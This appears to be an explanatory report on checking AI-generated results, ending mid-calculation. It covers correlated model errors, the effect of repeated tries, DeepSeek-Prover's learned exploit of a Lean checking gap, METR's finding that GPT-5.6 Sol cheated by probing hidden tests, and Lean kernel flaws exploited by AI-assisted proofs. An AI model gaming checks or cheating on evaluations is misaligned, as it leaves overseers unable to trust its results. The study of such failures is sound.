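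A reviewer can also get a high detection rate by objecting to everything. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) asked three models whether published articles had "clear errors". The models answered yes for most of the articles, and one did so for nearly all. In *SciReview*, a test in which experts planted errors in research texts, GPT-5.4 found 62% of the errors on average. Its score fell to 10% when a single false alarm disqualified the whole review, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 45% under the same rule. Most of the systems that Zubeldia and colleagues tested had a false-positive rate below 10% on unaltered papers.

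False alarms use up the expert time that the AI system was supposed to save. Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a model that lists ten possible problems each time it reads a paper and has a 10% chance of including the critical one. After ten runs, an expert has to examine about 100 objections to find one that matters.

### Separating the search for errors from their validation

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, designed a checker called OSVerify to reduce this work. It is meant for hard problems, where an AI system produces many candidate solutions and few are correct. Losing a correct one is costly, so OSVerify first limits the false rejection rate, for example to 5%, and then tries to reject as many wrong solutions as it can. It works in four steps:

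1. A model called the proposer reads the whole solution, then each half, then each quarter, and lists possible errors in every part.
2. A second model, the validator, takes one proposed error at a time, with the full solution in view. It decides whether the error is imaginary, minor, or serious enough to invalidate the solution.
3. The validator repeats this 16 times for each proposed error. The share of "serious" verdicts is that error's score.
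4. OSVerify rejects the solution if the highest score reaches a chosen threshold.

The design assumes that judging a specific objection is easier than finding one. If so, the proposer can list many doubtful objections, because the validator will discard most of the bad ones.

Nie and colleagues compared OSVerify with a simple vote, in which the same model judges the whole solution 16 times. They deliberately used fairly weak models, to imitate problems that are too hard for the checker to solve. With a false rejection rate of at most 5% and the open model gpt-oss-120b, these were the false acceptance rates:

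| Test | Vote | OSVerify | OSVerify with trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (competition problems) | 62% | 30% | 10% |
| Hard2Verify (competition problems) | 31% | 15% | 17% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research problems) | 64% | 42% | 38% |

On average, experts would have to read 46% fewer wrong solutions than with the vote, or 57% fewer with the trained validator. The number of accepted solutions they read for each correct one is the inverse of the probability that an accepted solution is correct:

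1 + (1 − b)f / (bs)

If 5% of candidate solutions to research problems are correct and s is 0.95, experts would read about 14 solutions for each correct one after a vote, 9.4 after OSVerify and 8.5 with the trained validator. Even with the trained validator, a solution that passes has only about a 12% chance of being correct. OSVerify is therefore useful for deciding what experts should read, but it does not replace their reading.

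The rates are probably somewhat optimistic, because Nie and colleagues chose each threshold on the same solutions they used for the evaluation. On new problems, these thresholds may reject more than 5% of the correct solutions. When Nie and colleagues allowed no false rejections, the untrained version with gpt-oss-120b rejected none of the wrong Putnam100 solutions.

Run with stronger models, OSVerify also found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints it checked. OpenAI's own models had overlooked these mistakes, and experts confirmed them. The preprints' main conclusions held after corrections. The number of false objections OSVerify raised is not reported, so these results show that it can find subtle errors but don't give an error rate. In another paper, OSVerify found a mistake that human readers and 12 rounds of review by two other AI systems had missed.

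### Shared errors

If 12 reviews had each had an independent chance of one half of catching that mistake, all of them would have missed it only once in 4,096 cases. But repeated reviews are rarely independent. Suppose each of two checkers misses a share m of errors, and r is the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

m² + r × m × (1 − m)

If two checkers each miss 10% of errors and their misses are independent, both miss 1% of errors. If their misses have a correlation of 0.4, both miss 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 4.6%. The second checker then catches about half of the errors that the first one missed, compared with nine-tenths if the misses were independent.

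This makes a large difference on hard problems. Suppose 5% of results are correct, and 95% of the correct ones pass both checkers (s = 0.95). A result that passes both is then correct with probability 0.83 if 1% of incorrect results also pass both (f = 1%), but only 0.52 if 4.6% do.

Software engineers once hoped to avoid shared errors by having separate teams write the same program. Knight and Leveson tested this approach in 1986 with 27 versions that programmers had written independently from one specification. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Working separately did not prevent shared errors, probably because some parts of a problem are hard for everyone.

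Language models also tend to make the same mistakes as each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

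Tempting wrong options probably explain some of this, and they would attract people too. But shared mistakes make checking less reliable whatever their cause. Suppose a judge works out its own answer to each question and accepts the producer's answer if the two match. It then accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. If the judge is wrong on half of the questions that the producer got wrong, and gives the same wrong answer on 60% of that half, it accepts 30% of the producer's wrong answers, so f is 30%. If it instead chose at random among three wrong answers whenever it was wrong, f would be 17%. Kim and colleagues found that judges of this kind overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company.

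More accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies built them. If that pattern continues, better models will make fewer mistakes, but a second model will catch a smaller share of those that remain.

Models' forecasting errors are also strongly correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three models from different companies. An unexpected event surprises every forecaster, so some correlation is unavoidable, but the paper cites typical values of only 0.1 to 0.3 for people.

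### Which differences between checkers help

Running the same model several times can expose errors that appear in only some runs, but a value that the model gets wrong in the same way each time will look reliable. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026), seven models each extracted the same data from research papers five times. Across the models, 76.4% of the values were right in every run, 19.2% were right in only some runs, and 4.4% were wrong in every run.

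Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models agreed when both were wrong. On the question set with more answer options, being from the same company added about 7 percentage points to this rate, and sharing a base architecture added about 8. The rate was still far above chance for models that had neither in common.

Taking a majority vote doesn't solve the problem either. A vote of 15 models on the Colombian law questions was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the votes didn't show which model to believe.

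A search for errors can make better use of different models, because one valid objection is enough to reject a result and someone can examine it separately. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) ran the same reviewing tool with Claude Opus 4.7, with GPT-5.5 and with a group of more efficient models, whose findings it counted together. All three flagged only about 32% of what at least one of them flagged. Pooling their objections should therefore catch more errors than a vote would, but also raise more false alarms, some of which a validator like OSVerify's could then remove. The same paper found that human and AI reviewers mostly flag different paragraphs, which is a reason to use both, although it doesn't show that either group's objections are right.

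The clearest measured gains come from giving a checker information or tools it otherwise lacks. When Zubeldia and colleagues tested checkers on astrophysics papers, letting Claude run code and look things up raised its detection of numerical errors from 79% to 91% and of mathematical errors from 55% to 71%, with the same model and essentially the same instructions. It did not improve detection of general errors, such as contradictions between sections. Their own system, which has to download and read the cited papers, caught 47% of the false claims about citations, while no other system caught more than 27%. This advantage disappeared in machine learning, probably because the models already knew that literature.

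Checkers that work differently can still miss the same errors, and even two separate proof-checking programs have accepted the same invalid proof. Measuring how many errors two checkers both miss is therefore better than assuming that they are independent. If each misses 10 of the same 100 planted errors, they would both miss about one if they were independent, but the actual number could be anywhere from 0 to 10.

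## Results selected or trained to pass the check

A false acceptance rate usually describes results that go through a check once, but an AI system can often try again until something passes. Suppose a checker accepts 1% of wrong results and the system submits 100 wrong candidates for the same problem. If each passes or fails independently of the others, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

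The checker still rejects 99% of wrong candidates, but the user sees only one candidate that passed. The *selection effect* is the increase in wrong accepted results when a producer tries many candidates against the same checker or trains against it.

### Why more tries lower reliability

On a single problem, more tries don't make an accepted result less likely to be correct, as long as every try has the same chance of being right. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a producer that makes N candidates and submits one of those that pass, chosen at random. Let q = bs + (1 − b)f be the share of candidates that pass. The probability of submitting a correct result is then

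(bs / q) × (1 − (1 − q)^N)

The first factor is the formula for a passed check, and the second is the chance that at least one candidate passes. More tries push the second factor towards 1 but don't change the first, so the product can't exceed the first factor.

Reliability falls because some problems are harder than others. Take 100 problems, of which the system solves 50 in half of its tries and can't solve the other 50 at all. The checker accepts 95% of correct candidates and 1% of wrong ones, and the system stops at the first candidate that passes:

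| Tries allowed per problem | Correct results accepted | Wrong results accepted | Share of accepted results that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 0.75 | 97% |
| 10 | 49 | 5 | 90% |
| 100 | 49 | 32 | 61% |

After ten tries, the system has solved nearly every problem it can solve. It spends the other 90 tries on problems where only a wrong candidate can pass the check.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this with two collections of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. Language models wrote at least 200 programs for each HumanEval task and 50 for each MBPP task. A program was accepted if it passed the original tests and counted as correct if it passed a much larger set. On HumanEval, the share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of tries, because the models solved the easy tasks within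 a few tries. The rise was steep for Llama 3.1 70B and gradual for the Code Llama models, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

They also calculated how many tries to allow before stopping. If a correct program earns 1 point and an accepted wrong one loses 4, the best number was five or fewer for all four models in the comparison, even with no points deducted for the tries. With a high enough penalty for wrong programs, the best number is zero. Many weak models could not match a single try by GPT-4o even with unlimited tries, because too many of their accepted programs were wrong. Most of this gap came from tasks with poor tests. The models are old and the tasks are short, so the exact numbers probably don't apply to current systems, but any checker that accepts some wrong results limits what more tries can achieve.

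In Iyengar's analysis of public data, the share of wrong HumanEval programs that passed the original tests rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Applying the weak model's rate to the strong model would therefore underestimate this share by a factor of about 20. Iyengar advises measuring the checker's error rates again whenever the producer changes. The rise is compatible with the finding that a weak model's accepted programs are wrong more often, because a weak model also writes more wrong programs. Suppose the weak model writes a correct program 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, and all correct programs pass. Then 88% of the weak model's accepted programs are correct, compared with 97% of the strong model's.

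Asking more AI judges helps only if they disagree about the wrong answers. In the same analysis, a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, were each accepted by at least six of eight judges. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single one raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it lowered that share by a quarter.

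### Training on the checker's verdict

Trying many candidates doesn't change the AI system, but training does. In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task many times and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. If the reward is for passing a check, training reinforces both correct results and undetected wrong ones. On problems the system can't solve, only attempts that exploit a flaw in the check earn a reward.

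*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the Chinese company DeepSeek that writes proofs for the proof assistant Lean. In reinforcement learning, each attempt earned a reward of 1 if the software accepted the proof and 0 if it didn't. Every round covered 256 theorems with 32 attempts at each, or 8,192 attempts. A trick that occurs in one attempt in 10,000 would therefore turn up in more than half of the rounds. If the trick passes the check, training makes it more common, so an f measured before training is a poor guide to f afterwards.

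Something like this seems to have happened. The paper's appendix contained two proofs of problems from PutnamBench, which draws on a university mathematics competition. Members of the Lean community discussed the results in *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, a forum thread that Jiang (2025) started, where a reader pointed out on 1 May 2025 that the two proofs didn't seem to prove anything non-trivial. Others reran the proofs and found them incomplete. They found the same fault in one of the 439 solutions DeepSeek had released for miniF2F, a set of 488 problems, many from competitions.

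Rute (2025) summarises the cause in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*. In unusual circumstances, an old version of Lean gave no warning that a proof had a gap. The proof never reached the kernel, the small core of Lean that decides whether a proof is valid, but DeepSeek's software apparently accepted it because there was no warning. Newer versions of Lean had already fixed the flaw. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) counts at least three affected proofs and warns that systems trained in this way will exploit any loophole that increases their reward.

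Nobody has shown exactly how the system learned the trick. Rute notes that DeepSeek's paper describes the pattern as common in the smaller version of the model. A developer of the previous version, which relied on warnings in the same way, wrote in Jiang's thread that he had never seen the pattern in that version. Both observations suggest that training reinforced it. The effect on the published scores was small. The faulty miniF2F proof came from the half of the problems that DeepSeek used in training, so the score of 88.9% on the other half did not change.

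### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

Exploits distorted a measurement far more in June 2026, when METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids, for example to find out about hidden tests instead of solving the task.

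METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting cheating as success gives more than 270 hours. Excluding attempts that involved cheating gives 71 hours, but the interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours because this exclusion removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

Even the lowest figure could be too high if METR missed some of the cheating, or too low if the model could have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly. METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied instead on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research. Cheating could have affected those other scores too. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication,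 though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

METR did not establish that training caused the cheating, and it thinks prompts and task wording also affect how often a model cheats.

### Checks the producer has never trained on

One remedy is to withhold a check until the producer has finished. Suppose a second checker examines the 82 results in the table above that passed after up to 100 tries. If it accepts 95% of correct results and 5% of wrong ones, and its mistakes are independent of the first checker's, it would keep about 47 of the 49 correct results and fewer than 2 of the 32 wrong ones. This would bring the share that are correct from 61% back to about 97%. Stroebl and colleagues needed a check of this kind to find the problem, because if they had used only the original tests, every accepted program would have counted as correct.

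A withheld check becomes less useful the more often people act on its results. If the producer can revise whatever fails it, or a developer releases whichever version of a model does best on it, the check becomes part of the selection process. The same concern applies to a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a task. METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train on the chain of thought, because such training could push a model to conceal its intentions. If later models showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, METR might worry more, since the models could have learned to evade detection. METR inferred this risk by reasoning and did not measure it in its test.

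A random audit of the accepted results, with a sample the producer can't predict, works even if nobody knows f, but it can easily miss a rare exploit. A random sample of 50 of DeepSeek's 439 miniF2F solutions would have had only an 11% chance of including the faulty one. Auditors should therefore take extra samples from the hardest problems, where a correct solution is least likely and an exploit is most useful. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) audited accepted proofs and flagged one, by the smaller DeepSeek model, that had passed the ordinary check despite a gap. The proof was again for a Putnam competition problem. These are individual cases, so they don't show how often audits catch exploits.

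For mathematics, the best-supported remedy is a separate final checker. The proof-writing system in *NanoProof* (2026) found 12 incorrect proofs that passed an early version of the tool it used during its search. All the proofs reported in the paper were also checked in Lean itself, which doesn't depend on that tool. In *A better Lean checker* (2025), Rute proposes an officially supported program that would compare each finished proof with a statement written by someone else, because code placed before a theorem can change the theorem's meaning. By December 2025 two such programs existed, SafeVerify and Comparator, though in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (2025) Rute still considered Comparator a beta version at best.

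People disagree about whether training should use the strict check as well. One participant in the discussion of Rute's proposal objected that rechecking everything is too slow during training. Another argued that a slower check is less of a burden than repairing a model that has already learned an exploit, and *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* also recommends the strictest possible check for the reward. Using the strictest check is probably right for proofs, because a strict proof checker leaves little to exploit. A test suite leaves much more, so the results still need an independent check, and someone who trains on all of the available tests will have none left for it.

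Whoever delivers a result should report how many attempts it took, including abandoned ones. If each wrong candidate has probability f of passing the check, the chance that at least one of N wrong candidates passes is at most N × f, whether or not the attempts are independent. To guarantee that this chance is at most 1% over 100 attempts, f has to be at most 0.01%. The estimate of f has to come from similar problems and candidates.

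Reports on proof-writing systems often give the number of attempts. Ren and colleagues report that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 82.4% of the miniF2F test problems with 32 attempts at each and 88.9% with 8,192. Lin et al. (2026), in *Goedel-Prover-V2*, report that their system solved 86 PutnamBench problems with 184 attempts at each, while DeepSeek's solved 47 with 1,024. Without the numbers of attempts, readers couldn't tell how much of a difference in scores came from a better system and how much from more attempts.

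### When training against a checker improves results

A sound checker never accepts a wrong result, so f is zero and extra tries can only help. If a system solves a problem in 1% of its tries, and the checker accepts every correct solution, the system has a 63% chance of solving it within 100 tries. The arithmetic is the same as in the first example, but every accepted result is now correct. Training against such a checker reinforces only correct results.

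It would be hard to explain the progress of proof-writing systems by exploits alone. Although the original check was flawed, 438 of the 439 miniF2F solutions that DeepSeek released also passed a stricter one. Goedel-Prover-V2 has since solved 88.1% of miniF2F problems, with 32 attempts per problem, using a model about a twentieth the size of DeepSeek's.

But the checker and the software around it both have to be sound for everything the producer can submit. DeepSeek's check failed in the surrounding software, and even kernels have occasionally had flaws. An imperfect checker can still be good enough for a small number of tries. Iyengar shows that, compared with a checker that never accepts wrong results, it lowers the chance of submitting a correct result by at most N × f. With ten tries and an f of 0.1%, the loss is at most one percentage point. This applies only to selection among candidates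 from a fixed model, because training can raise f.

The check also has to test what people want. Some coding benchmarks have faulty tests, and a system trained on them can improve its score without writing better programs. Similarly, training against a sound proof checker will make a system better at meeting a program's specification, but if the specification leaves out something users need, the system may still not provide it.

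## Machine-checked proofs and the programs that check them

A proof assistant checks a long proof using a much shorter program called the kernel. If the kernel is correct, nobody has to read the proof to know that its conclusion follows.

### How a kernel checks a proof

In Lean, a mathematical statement is a type, in the programmer's sense of a description of what kind of value something is. A proof of the statement is a value of that type. Take the statement "if p and q are both true, then q and p are both true". A proof of "p and q" is a pair, with a proof of p followed by a proof of q. A proof of the whole statement is therefore a function that takes such a pair and returns one in the other order:

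h ↦ (second part of h, first part of h)

This function is called the proof term. The kernel works out its type by fixed rules. The second part of h proves q and the first part proves p, so the function returns a proof of "q and p", and the kernel accepts it. A function that returned h unchanged would prove "p and q", so the kernel would reject it, although any mathematician can see that the two statements mean the same thing.

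People and AI systems rarely write proof terms directly. They use tactics, which are programs that construct the terms. A tactic with a bug may construct a wrong term, but the kernel rejects it, so users don't have to trust the tactics or the AI system that chose them. A long proof consists of many definitions and smaller theorems, each with its own term. The kernel checks them one at a time and can use earlier ones when checking later ones.

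Axioms are statements that the kernel accepts without proof. Lean has three standard ones, which mathematicians routinely accept. One of them allows choosing an element from any nonempty collection. But anyone can add an axiom, even the theorem they want to prove, so the kernel shows only that a statement follows from the axioms its proof uses.

Proof assistants differ in whether they keep the whole proof. In Isabelle, theorems belong to a protected type, and only the kernel's functions, which implement the rules of logic, can create them. Isabelle normally doesn't keep the whole proof, which saves space. Lean keeps the proof term, so a separate program can check it again later.

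A kernel checks every step of a proof in the same way, so its false acceptance rate f doesn't depend on the proof's length or the difficulty of the mathematics. It accepts an invalid proof only if the proof triggers a flaw in the kernel's code. It will then accept that proof every time, so running it again won't catch the error.

### Lean's ladder of checks

The reference manual for Lean recommends different checks for honest and malicious proofs. An honest proof may contain mistakes, while a malicious one may exploit bugs or be written to mislead the user. The manual treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. This is sensible even if nobody intends harm, because an AI system that keeps trying until a proof passes can find a bug by accident.

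Each check in the manual covers failures that the ones above it can miss:

| Check | What happens | What it newly rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Double check mark in the editor | The kernel accepts a proof of the statement | A gap in this proof, or a faulty tactic |
| List of axioms | Lean lists every axiom the proof relies on | A gap in an earlier theorem, or an added assumption |
| lean4checker | The kernel checks the stored proofs again | A theorem that bypassed the kernel |
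| Comparator | A separate tool compares the proof with a trusted statement | A changed statement, or code that interferes with the check |

Lean can show a check mark on a theorem that relies on another theorem whose proof is unfinished. Users can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and Lean then treats the missing part as an axiom, which appears in the list of axioms the theorem depends on. The list also shows which proofs rely on compiled code for a calculation. These proofs depend on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel, and external checkers can't check them.

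Lean code can also run arbitrary programs while it compiles, and such a program could add a theorem to Lean's memory without sending it through the kernel. The lean4checker tool catches this by replaying the stored proofs, but it relies on the stored files being in the correct format. A determined attacker could supply damaged files or take over the computer during compilation.

Comparator comes from the organisation that develops Lean, and it is the kind of officially supported tool that Rute had proposed. According to the documentation for Lean's *Comparator*, it works like this:

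1. Someone the user trusts writes the statement in a "challenge" file, with the proof left out.
2. Comparator compiles the challenge and the submitted solution in a sandbox, which restricts what their code can do to the rest of the computer.
3. It exports both as plain data.
4. It confirms that the solution proves the same statement and that every definition used in the statement is the same in both files.
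5. It confirms that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
6. It sends the exported proof through the kernel, and through other kernels if the user wants.

The fourth step is necessary because a solution could keep a theorem's name but change what the words in the theorem mean. The user also has to run Comparator before compiling the solution in any other way, since the solution's code could otherwise alter the challenge file.

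Some challenges require the solver to supply a definition as well as a proof, and these are easy to game. Suppose a challenge is meant to settle whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. It leaves a blank for the answer and requires a proof that the hypothesis is equivalent to whatever fills the blank. A solver can fill the blank with the Riemann hypothesis itself. The proof is then trivial, and the kernel accepts it. Comparator's documentation therefore requires another check, possibly by a person, for such challenges.

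### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The largest test of this approach so far began on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page note saying that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann hypothesized in 1859 that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from a series of well-understood exceptions. The zeta function encodes the prime numbers, and if the hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to a given size always stays close to a known estimate.

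Alpöge's timeline for the work runs from 6 October to 16 November. He published Lean code but no paper. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) puts the code at 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. In his note, he wrote that he was presenting a complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". He also mentioned a prose version of more than 250,000 pages. According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), he said on 23 November that the prose version was a joke.

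There were good reasons to be suspicious. Anthropic sells Claude and had gone public the day before the announcement. Alpöge called the timing "horrible" but said the cynical explanation was false. Maier (2026) also points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year, and almost all of them are wrong. Suppose one claimed proof in a thousand is right and the checker accepts every correct proof. By the formula for a passed check, an accepted proof is then 99.9% likely to be right only if f, the chance that the checker accepts a wrong proof, is about one in a million or less. Expert reviewers accept wrong proofs far more often than that, so nearly all of the confidence in this proof has to come from the machine checks.

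### What each check ruled out

Other mathematicians began running these checks within a day. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo reports his in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a public log, which Maier summarises as it stood on 22 November.

**Compilation.** Both of them compiled all 175,187 files without errors. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), dozens of people had compiled the code by then. This rules out a broken or incomplete archive but little else, because code with gaps or added assumptions can still compile.

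**Axioms.** Alpöge's archive contains five main theorems, one for the Riemann hypothesis and four for a generalised version. All five depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so their proofs have no gaps marked "sorry" and don't assume their conclusions. A text search of the code also found no new axioms and no shortcuts around the kernel.

An extension of the proof shows why this check matters. On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to a broader family of functions. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that an independent check confirmed that the code compiles and uses exactly the three outside axioms the company had declared. These axioms stand for theorems from the literature, and somebody still has to confirm that they match. The extension is therefore less certain than Alpöge's proof, even though both pass the kernel.

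**Kernel replay.** Lean's kernel rechecked all 175,187 stored modules and accepted every one. The recheck mattered because some of the code uses tactics that skip Lean's usual early checks, leaving the kernel as the only safeguard.

The statement of the main theorem uses the definition of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's community library of mathematics. Loeffler and Stoll described that definition in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (July 2025), more than a year before the proof, so nobody could have adapted it to suit what Claude was able to prove. The Mathlib files that the proof uses are byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, and two separate tools confirmed that the theorems match the intended statements.

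Sutherland also noted that the proof, combined with earlier work in Lean, gives Robin's inequality, a statement about the sum of a number's divisors that is known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. This is some evidence that the definition in Mathlib has the intended meaning, since a badly wrong definition would be unlikely to lead to the right inequality.

The code was compiled a second time in a sandbox with no network connection. ENTER.CO reports that this build exported a proof identical to the first, byte for byte, across more than 61.5 billion bytes. This makes it unlikely that the code downloaded something during the first build or that the first computer had been tampered with. The export is inert data, so the independent checkers could read it without running any of Alpöge's code.

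**Independent checkers.** Four other programs accepted the exported proof. One, nanoda, is written in Rust and checked the 1,484,729 declarations that the five theorems depend on. Another, lean4lean, at first reached a limit on computing steps in five modules but accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit, according to Head Topics. The other two, con-leche and con-ron, have formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof.

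On 21 November, the day after Alpöge's announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities said in a joint statement, quoted by Mint (2026), that they had "full confidence" in the proof. Two organisations that support the development of Lean and Mathlib endorsed the statement. A day later, on 22 November, Comparator's kernel checks of the original proof and two runs of Lean's own kernel over the full export were still unfinished. Kevin Buzzard, a leading figure in machine-checked mathematics, said he was waiting for the Comparator result.

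Rubinstein ran his checks with Claude Code, a product of the company that announced the proof. This would be a serious objection if his were the only checks, but he published the scripts, and Sutherland and others reached the same results.

### A shorter proof and the attempts to explain it

On 25 November Luke Sernau, also at Anthropic, published a shorter version he wrote with colleagues and Claude. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original, and an edition meant for readers has about 300,000. Both prove the same five theorems.

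The next day, Rubinstein reported that the compact edition had passed Comparator after a five-hour run. All six kernels accepted it: two versions of Lean's own, along with nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. Rubinstein ran Comparator without its sandbox because his computers don't allow it, but Sutherland's runs in the sandbox gave the same result. The unfinished checks of the original therefore matter less, because the theorem is true if either proof is valid. However, the two proofs aren't independent evidence, since Sernau started from Alpöge's code.

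Mathematicians have verified the proof far better than they understand it. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with help from Claude and two other AI systems. It derives the hypothesis from a central inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further claims, none of which it proves outright, so the guide alone is not a proof. Root.cz mentions two longer accounts, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, also written with AI help, that no one had fully reviewed by 1 December. Root.cz knew of no serious error in the proof itself.

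Olga Holtz, a mathematician at Berkeley, posted a six-page note on the central argument on 2 December, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026). A short explanation can help mathematicians use the ideas and may eventually lead to a proof that people can check. But so far the note adds little to the probability that the theorem is true, because that probability is already high and comes almost entirely from the kernels.

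The Clay Mathematics Institute will pay its $1 million prize for a solution only after the proof has appeared in a suitable publication, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians around the world have accepted it. The institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. These rules suit proofs that people read, in which errors may take years to find. A machine check makes such errors much less likely, but the two-year wait would also give people time to find flaws in the checkers.

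The result is also narrower than some headlines suggested. The generalised version covers Dirichlet L-functions, which describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15 and so on. The proof doesn't settle similar conjectures about many other functions.

### Flaws in the checkers

Lean's kernel has had flaws, several of them in the four months before Alpöge's announcement. On 22 July 2026, its developers fixed one that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed a malicious program to make the kernel accept a proof of any statement. According to the release notes for Lean (2026) version 4.32.1, the program had to run in the same process as the kernel, where simpler attacks were already possible. Comparator runs the two in separate processes, so this flaw did not affect it.

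A more serious flaw came to light a few days later. The Collatz conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the conjecture in Lean, produced with AI assistance. It had no gaps and Lean's kernel accepted it, but it was invalid.

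skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the developers' account of what had gone wrong. For certain unusual definitions, the kernel failed to check one of the parts. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, from which anything follows, and reported it. The developers had a fix ready an hour later. Lean's earlier checks would have caught the faulty definition, but a program could send it straight to the kernel and avoid them. This time Comparator was affected too, as the notes for Lean (2026) version 4.32.2 acknowledge.

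The false disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, even though nanoda checked the part that Lean's kernel skipped. That version had a separate flaw, which somebody else had reported and nanoda's developer had fixed a week before Gopinathan's report. The proof put an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted in the part that Lean's kernel skipped. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same flaw as Lean's kernel because its code for these definitions was adapted from Lean's.

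After this, the developers looked for more problems. The notes for Lean (2026) version 4.33.0, released on 10 August, list five soundness flaws, which could make Lean accept a false theorem, and a possible sixth. Two of the five, including the one behind the Collatz disproof, affected people who used Comparator without an additional kernel. It is hard to say whether such a list should lower confidence in Lean. It shows that the kernel was less reliable than many people assumed, but each repair also makes the next exploit harder to find. Developers can also use the AI systems that might exploit a flaw to find it first.

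In late November, the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site run by Lean, had results for 36 checkers, some of them variants of one another, on 97 invalid proofs. Lean's kernel, nanoda and lean4lean rejected all 97. Con-leche and con-ron rejected 94 and declined to judge the other three. Nine of the 36 accepted at least one invalid proof, and six of those nine accepted the same one.

If those six had made their mistakes independently, the chance that all of them would wrongly accept even one of the 97 proofs would have been about one in six million. Some parts of Lean's logic are evidently hard for everyone to implement, just as some parts of a specification were hard for all of Knight and Leveson's programmers. The perfect scores are also weaker evidence than they look, because people chose the 97 proofs to test particular features. The proofs aren't a random sample, so we can't use the rule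 of three to get an upper limit on f from 97 correct rejections.

### Why the error rates do not simply multiply

News reports on the Riemann proof treat the number of checkers as strong evidence that it is correct. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be in another. Understanding AI adds that the proof could be wrong only if all of the checkers have undiscovered bugs. Both claims are reasonable, but neither rules out what happened in July, when one proof exploited different bugs in two checkers.

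Suppose that each of two kernels has a 5% chance of containing an undiscovered flaw, and that a flaw, if there is one, lets through one in a million ordinary mistakes. An ordinary mistake then passes a given kernel with probability

0.05 × 0.000001 = 0.00000005

or 1 in 20 million. If the kernels are independent, it passes both with a probability of 1 in 400 trillion, which is small enough to ignore.

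The calculation is different for a producer that can find flaws and combine them. Such a producer doesn't have to wait for a mistake that happens to trigger both flaws. It can succeed whenever both kernels have one, and the probability of that is

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025

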